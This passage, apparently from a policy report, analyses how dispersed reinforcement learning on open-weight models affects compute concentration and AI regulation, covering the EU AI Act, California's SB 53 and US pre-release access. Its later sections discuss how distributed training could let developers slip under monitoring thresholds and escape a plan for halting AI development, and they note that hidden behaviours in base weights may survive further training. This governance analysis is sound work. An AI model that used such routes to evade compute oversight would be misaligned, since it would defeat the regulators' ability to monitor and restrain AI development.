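Waiting lowers the cost of a fixed level of ability more than dispersal does. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, someone who only needs to run a model can match the 36% saving from dispersal by waiting nine weeks. But the estimate covers the cost of running a model, while dispersal lowers the cost of training one, so the two savings are not interchangeable.

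### Computing the laboratories do not use

At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power, and the five best-equipped frontier laboratories together probably used less than half. This counts against the view that small developers cannot find the hardware.

Five frontier laboratories probably had under half of the world's operating AI computing capacity in December 2025. Epoch AI's September estimates measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same processing power. Its median estimates for that December are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI, a total of 6.1 million. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide, and the five laboratories had 38% of them. If installation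 takes six months, only 12 million were in operation, and the laboratories' share was 51%.

On the first assumption, about 10 million H100-equivalents remained for everyone else. One per cent of that is 100,000, nearly 200 times as many GPUs as DeepSeek used for R1. But other people already use most of this computing power, for instance to recommend videos or run open-weight models. Renting 100,000 H100s for a year at October's average of $2.74 an hour would cost $2.4 billion.

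Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A small developer that needs data-centre GPUs will often rent them from a company that owns, invests in or supplies one of the leading laboratories.

Even a minority share gives a laboratory a very large advantage over a small developer. If OpenAI could have used its whole fleet at once, it would have completed R1's 147,000 GPU-hours in five minutes and the two months of work on INTELLECT-3 in 25 minutes.

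The laboratories' share of the world's computing is also likely to rise. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the leaders' budgets slowed to that rate, a 36% saving would equal almost six months of growth. Dispersal would then be more valuable than it is now, but much less computing would be left for others to rent.

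### Experiments and AI-assisted research

A leading laboratory uses most of its research computing for work other than final training runs. A rival with cheaper rollouts still has to work out which experiments to run, and a laboratory that can test many more ideas will usually find better ones.

Published research narrows the frontier laboratories' advantage. Khatri and colleagues' study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which would cost more than $800,000 at $2 each, and anyone can use its recipe for free. Its curves also let a developer predict from a short run whether a longer one is worth paying for. This helps small teams more than large ones because they can afford fewer mistakes. But OpenAI can use the findings too, and the study cost only about 0.02% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

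AI models that do research could widen the gap again. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The estimate is also weaker evidence about messy, open-ended work than about tasks with a clear goal.

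If the estimate is right and a small developer is still improving at the old pace, Anthropic's lead over that developer would grow by a month every month, measured at the old pace. This would cancel a four-month benefit from dispersal in four months and extend a six-month lead to eighteen months after a year.

Laboratories can now turn computing into research labour as well as rollouts, and testing each new idea from an AI researcher takes more GPUs. This is the strongest reason to think that concentrated computing could sustain a lead. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of the company's plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without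 it.

That expectation is also a reason for doubt, because it implies that several laboratories are getting the same help. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic did badly against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, even though METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic's research was already speeding up by then. AI-assisted research may therefore keep a group of rich laboratories ahead of the rest without keeping any one of them in first place.

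Small developers can also use AI agents to do research, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to most of their models and good open-weight models are free to download. This would speed up a start-up's progress too, so assuming that it continues at the old pace is too pessimistic. But a start-up pays retail prices for agents that the laboratories run at cost, gets each new model only after the laboratories release it, and has far fewer GPUs to test the agents' suggestions.

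## Rules that rely on a few large developers

Most rules for advanced AI apply to models trained with a very large amount of computing. This approach is attractive partly because only a few companies can afford to train such models, so regulators know whom to watch. A firm that runs RL on an open-weight model needs much less computing of its own and may fall outside the rules. The cheap replications of 2025 were far below every threshold, but Cursor's Composer 2.5 may count among the most closely regulated models under the EU's test, even though its base model does not.

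### Four properties of computing

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control computing more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. Large clusters are detectable because tens of thousands of chips need a large building and dozens of megawatts of power. Computing is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Supply is also concentrated because one company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and a few others supply the machines it needs.

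Dispersed RL on open weights affects these properties differently depending on whether the change comes from the free weights, the rented compute or the dispersed training.

| Property | Free base weights | Renting | Scattering the rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Weaker, because the remaining run can be small | Stronger, because the cloud company keeps billing records | Weaker, because the rollouts need no large site |
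| Excludable | Lost for the weights, intact for the chips | Intact, because a cloud company can refuse a customer | Weaker, because there are more owners |
| Quantifiable | Harder, because two developers each did part of the training | Easier, because GPU-hours appear on a bill | Intact for the coordinator, harder for outsiders |
| Few chip suppliers | Intact | Intact | Intact |

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that decentralised training might make computing harder to detect, but RL runs were already inconspicuous when done in one place. On their figures, a system of eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 512 such GPUs, the number DeepSeek used for R1, would draw about 650 kilowatts. That is a fortieth of what their example cluster of 20,000 chips draws, and less than 1% of the capacity of the largest data centres of 2023, of which there were about 140. Free base weights therefore hide a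 run more than decentralising it does, because they remove the need for pre-training, the conspicuous part.

Dispersed training does more to weaken governments' ability to keep chips from particular users. American export controls cover data-centre chips but exempt consumer hardware such as gaming cards, and Sastry and colleagues warn that this exemption could defeat the purpose of the controls as consumer chips improve. So far the problem is limited to small models, because larger ones don't fit well in a gaming card's memory.

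Dispersing a run across sites lowers the price of each FLOP but not the number of FLOP the run needs. A run that exceeds a legal compute threshold on one cluster would also exceed it on a hundred sites, provided that someone adds up the compute used at all of them.

### The EU AI Act and firms that modify a model

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models at two levels. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce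 the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

At the 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for GLM-4.6, 10²³ FLOP cost about $225,000 and 10²⁵ FLOP about $22 million. A well-funded university group could afford to reach the lower threshold, but few of the developers covered here could afford to reach the higher one.

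A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new model if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only what it changed, such as its new training data. The European Commission expects modifiers to exceed this threshold only in exceptional cases, according to its *General FAQ*.

If the firm doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The lower threshold is so small that INTELLECT-3's first supervised stage reached nearly half of it before any RL. That stage put 217 billion tokens through 12 billion active parameters, or about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. If a publisher keeps its training compute secret, the firms that build on its model can therefore come under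 the rules much sooner.

### Whether rollouts count

The Act's preamble lists reinforcement learning among the usual training methods, as the European Commission (2025) noted when it consulted on the guidelines. But the guidelines do not mention rollouts, and they define training compute in two ways.

To decide whether a model has systemic risk, a provider counts the cumulative compute used to train it, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even if the provider later discards that data. Rollouts are text that a model generates for its own training, so the compute used to generate them almost certainly counts, including for those that Prime Intellect discarded in training INTELLECT-2.

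For other models, training compute includes only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. The learner's compute clearly qualifies, but lawyers could argue either way about rollouts. The learner needs them to update the weights, though generating them doesn't itself change the weights. Rollouts took about 80% of the FLOP in INTELLECT-2's training, so excluding them would leave only about a fifth of a similar run's compute to be counted.

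Neither definition includes experiments that serve only to inform the researchers, or the training of a stronger model from which the developer distils. The total compute behind a model can therefore be much larger than the figure its provider has to report.

### R1-Zero and Composer 2.5 under the one-third test

Suppose that another firm had downloaded DeepSeek's V3-Base and carried out the RL that produced R1-Zero. The standard estimate is:

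*RL compute* = 8 × *active weights* × *tokens generated*

Of the 8 FLOP per active weight per token, 2 are for generating the token and 6 are for learning from it. R1-Zero had 37 billion active weights and generated about 21 billion tokens, assuming an average answer of 4,000 tokens, so its RL took about 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. V3-Base took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, and the threshold for becoming a provider is a third of that, or about 10²⁴. The firm would have used 0.6% of the threshold. Leaving out token generation would lower the figure to 0.5%, and assuming that every answer ran to the maximum length would raise it to about 6%. In all three cases, the firm would have been too far below the threshold to count as a provider, even though its model roughly matched o1 in competition maths.

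Composer 2.5 is at the other extreme. Training its base model, Kimi K2.5, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier was 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Cursor said that 85% of the total compute went into its own further training, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 17 times the threshold.

The guidelines also require a developer that starts from existing weights to include the compute used to produce them in its cumulative total. On that basis, Composer 2.5 is above the threshold for systemic risk, while leading open-weight models are below it.

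| Model | Estimated training compute, in FLOP | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-Base | 3 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| GLM-4.6 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% |
| Composer 2.5, including its base | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 times |

Cursor did not explain how it calculated the 85%, and the figure might include computing that the EU doesn't count. If only a tenth of Cursor's further training counted, the company would still be a provider, but the total would fall just short of 10²⁵. Cursor could also argue that a model trained only for software engineering isn't general-purpose. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. But they treat code as a form of text, and programming covers a wide range of work.

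When the European Commission published the one-third test in July 2025, it wrote that few modifications might meet it yet but that the number could grow. Composer 2.5 appears to have met it within ten months. The test therefore works reasonably well for firms that use a lot of compute for later training, but it misses firms that get a large improvement from a little RL, as DeepSeek did with R1.

A limit in FLOP also allows more spending on RL than on pre-training, because GPUs do less arithmetic per hour during RL. 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $18 million at the rate of V3's pre-training and over $300 million at R1-Zero's rate. Later systems use their GPUs more efficiently, so the difference has probably narrowed.

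### Who answers for a scattered run in the EU

When many people or organisations train a model together, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider. For INTELLECT-2, that would be Prime Intellect, not the people who contributed GPUs. A fully decentralised run would have no coordinator, and the guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment. None of the leading RL projects has yet been run without a coordinator.

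A firm can also become responsible for a base model it barely changed. If the publisher clearly excludes the EU from its licence, and another firm builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the guidelines treat the second firm as the model's provider. A start-up using a Chinese base model would then have to document training it did not do and may know little about.

The Act may also cover models that a company never releases, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The guidelines give the example of a model used in internal processes that are essential to a product.

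*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any firm with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is therefore €15 million, roughly ten times what it cost to rent the GPUs for INTELLECT-3. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after these powers took effect.

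The thresholds may soon change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and that experts and EU governments wanted an update but the Commission had not committed to one. However, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities. In July, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ FLOP as the lower threshold.

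*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the upper threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. That would again limit the strictest rules to a few rich developers, but Composer 2.5 would be far below that threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, objects to FLOP thresholds more generally because they may quickly become a poor guide to risk. It points out that developers increasingly build on one another's models, whereas the Act assumes a simple chain from a model's maker to its users.

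### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the EU's guidelines, it explicitly counts reinforcement learning (RL) toward that total, along with the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. The law doesn't mention rollouts separately, but they are hard to leave out of the computing used for RL.

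All developers above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

Small developers are unlikely to reach 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $225 million at the same $2 per GPU-hour and 25% utilisation. The entire $130 million that Prime Intellect raised in July would not cover that cost. Even Composer 2.5 comes to only 39% of the threshold, counting all the computation behind its base model.

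The case would be harder if someone released an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A firm that added a little RL would then have a model above the threshold, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing, so the law doesn't seem to cover the firm. If the base model's publisher was outside California's jurisdiction, the most capable model that a small firm could offer might have no regulated developer in the state.

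### Access before release in the United States

The federal arrangements depend even more on the government knowing who the developers are. *Lawfare*'s *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

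On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *Lawfare* says these interventions amount to a licensing system in practice.

In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework uses a compute threshold, whether RL counts towards that threshold, or whether the framework covers a firm that further trains an open-weight model.

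The main difficulty would remain even if the details were public. Anthropic could withdraw its models because they run on computers it controls, but a publisher of open weights can only stop hosting a model and can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. American evaluators can test a Chinese open-weight model once it is on the internet, as CAISI has done several times, but by then everyone else can use it too. The 30 days of early access are therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, but the government is least likely to get them when the developer is in China.

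### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

The report by two Republican House committee chairmen that lists Chinese state support for open-weight developers also proposes restricting where companies may use those developers' models. It was published on 20 November and found that American start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

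The chairmen consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

Conditions on customers are one of the few controls that still work after a developer has released its weights. The government can refuse to buy a product that contains Kimi K2.5, even though it can't delete copies of the model. Enforcement would be difficult because a customer can't easily tell which base model a product uses. Cursor, for example, credited Moonshot for Composer 2's base model only after public pressure.

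The proposals would also need a rule for modified models. The House report includes Cursor among its examples, so it treats a model that an American firm trained much further as part of the problem. Most of the compute behind Composer 2.5 was Cursor's own, but extra training isn't guaranteed to remove a flaw or hidden behaviour in the original weights. The EU's one-third test would work poorly here because it measures how much a firm added, not what came with the original weights.

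Such a ban would remove the largest of the three savings for a small firm. A firm that wanted federal contracts would have to use an American base model, such as one of Ai2's, or pay for pre-training. Public money for American open models would lower that cost and put more base-model publishers under American law.

### Proliferation and the ability to restrain AI

Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to help spread advanced AI, especially if the developers that now release open weights stop doing so. They consider post-training, which includes RL, particularly suitable for scattered computers. They also warn that developers could split up training runs to avoid oversight thresholds.

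They nevertheless expect the largest companies to stay ahead. Fast memory accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, and dispersed training doesn't make it cheaper. For the same reason, they think export controls will remain relevant and suggest extending them to memory speed and the networking equipment inside a server. ECHO-2's results support the point about memory, since its gaming cards saved very little on the larger model.

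Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and society develops good defences in the meantime. Open-weight models are four to eight months behind, so defenders would have about that long to prepare for each new capability.

Barnett (2026) is much more worried. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *The Closing Window*, he asks whether governments could still halt AI development if they later decided they had to. The plan he considers would ban training above a compute threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and let rival countries check one another. It would fail if a developer could train a dangerous model on many clusters that were each too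 small to monitor.

Barnett rates progress in distributed training as difficult to reverse, and better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years at the lower rate, or in under seven months at the higher rate. A fall of a third in the price of rollouts is small by comparison and leaves the number of FLOP unchanged. On these figures, better algorithms and released weights threaten compute thresholds much more than dispersed RL does.

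Dispersed RL creates a different problem for Barnett's plan, which restricts training but lets people keep running existing models. Barnett accepts that future developments could blur the line between the two, and RL already does. A machine that generates rollouts does almost the same work as one that answers customers' questions, so a monitor looking for training might detect only the learner.

Barnett's plan also demands far more than the laws described above. He acknowledges that a government doesn't have to track nearly every chip in the world if it only wants developers to test their models and report accidents.

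Others see advantages in spreading the ability to train advanced models. Kryś and colleagues describe the argument that cheap, collectively owned models could keep people and countries from depending on a few companies. Dispersed training could also use private data, such as medical or vehicle records, without the owners handing it over. Sastry and colleagues say that strict licensing could keep out competitors or let large companies shape the rules in their favour.

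There is better evidence that open weights bring this benefit than that scattered GPUs do. Thousands of firms can adapt an open-weight model, whereas Prime Intellect controlled all the central parts of INTELLECT-2, and Cursor has become part of SpaceX.

### Other small groups that governments could regulate

If small firms can train strong models, governments might still be able to regulate the companies those firms depend on. These companies publish base models, rent out GPUs in the cloud or make chips. All three groups are fairly concentrated, but each gives a government a different kind of control.

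A handful of companies publish the strongest open weights, and a safety test before release would cover every firm that later builds on the model. The EU has some power over these companies because the AI Act applies to any company that offers a model there, even if the company is based elsewhere. But DeepSeek V3-Base, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2.5 are all below the threshold for systemic risk, so their publishers don't have to run the strictest tests unless the Commission designates the models. Models released under a free licence are also exempt from some paperwork, and their foreign publishers don't need a representative in the EU.

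Publishers could lose that exemption as they look for revenue. Under the guidelines, a licence is free only if it lets anyone use the model without payment or restrictions. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, so those licences probably don't qualify. Their publishers would then have to document the models and appoint a representative. But most of the leading publishers are in China, so the EU's main sanction would be to keep a model off its market. That would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

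Cloud companies are easier to regulate because five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and renting it out gives them information about their customers. Ansari says their billing records could be used today, since the companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Identity checks on customers could follow soon. A 2023 American executive order required such checks for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

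That order also shows how easily a rule about large clusters can miss RL. It required companies to report any cluster that was in a single data centre and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. The cluster used to train R1 had roughly 1/200 of that capacity.

Software can also look for signs of AI training in a cluster's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a test in which it was 95% accurate, but the customers were not trying to hide anything, and accuracy falls when training is spread over several providers. Even an accurate system would only show how much a customer was training, not whether the resulting model was dangerous. Smaller cloud companies would also have to take part, and Sarı's price index alone tracks 75 of them.

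Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent from the cloud instead. This would keep the chips in places that governments can inspect. Small developers could still train models, but those who can keep their GPUs busy would lose the option of buying, which was cheaper for them than renting at the end of 2026.

Chip makers are the most concentrated group, and dispersed RL doesn't change that. The gaming cards in ECHO-2 and the data-centre chips behind Composer 2 both came from Nvidia. But a chip maker usually has little control over a chip after selling it. Meters built into chips could record how much training the chips do, and Ansari cites a design that would take up less than 1% of an H100's circuitry. He also cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work had begun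 when he published in April 2026, they would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

Until then, the learner may be the most practical part of a dispersed run to regulate, because it has to stay in one place. Composer 2's learner needed a large professional cluster, whose owner would know the customer. ECHO-2's learner for an 8-billion-weight model needed only four A100s, too few for any regulator to notice. Models of that size are well behind the frontier today, but better algorithms keep reducing the size needed for a given ability.
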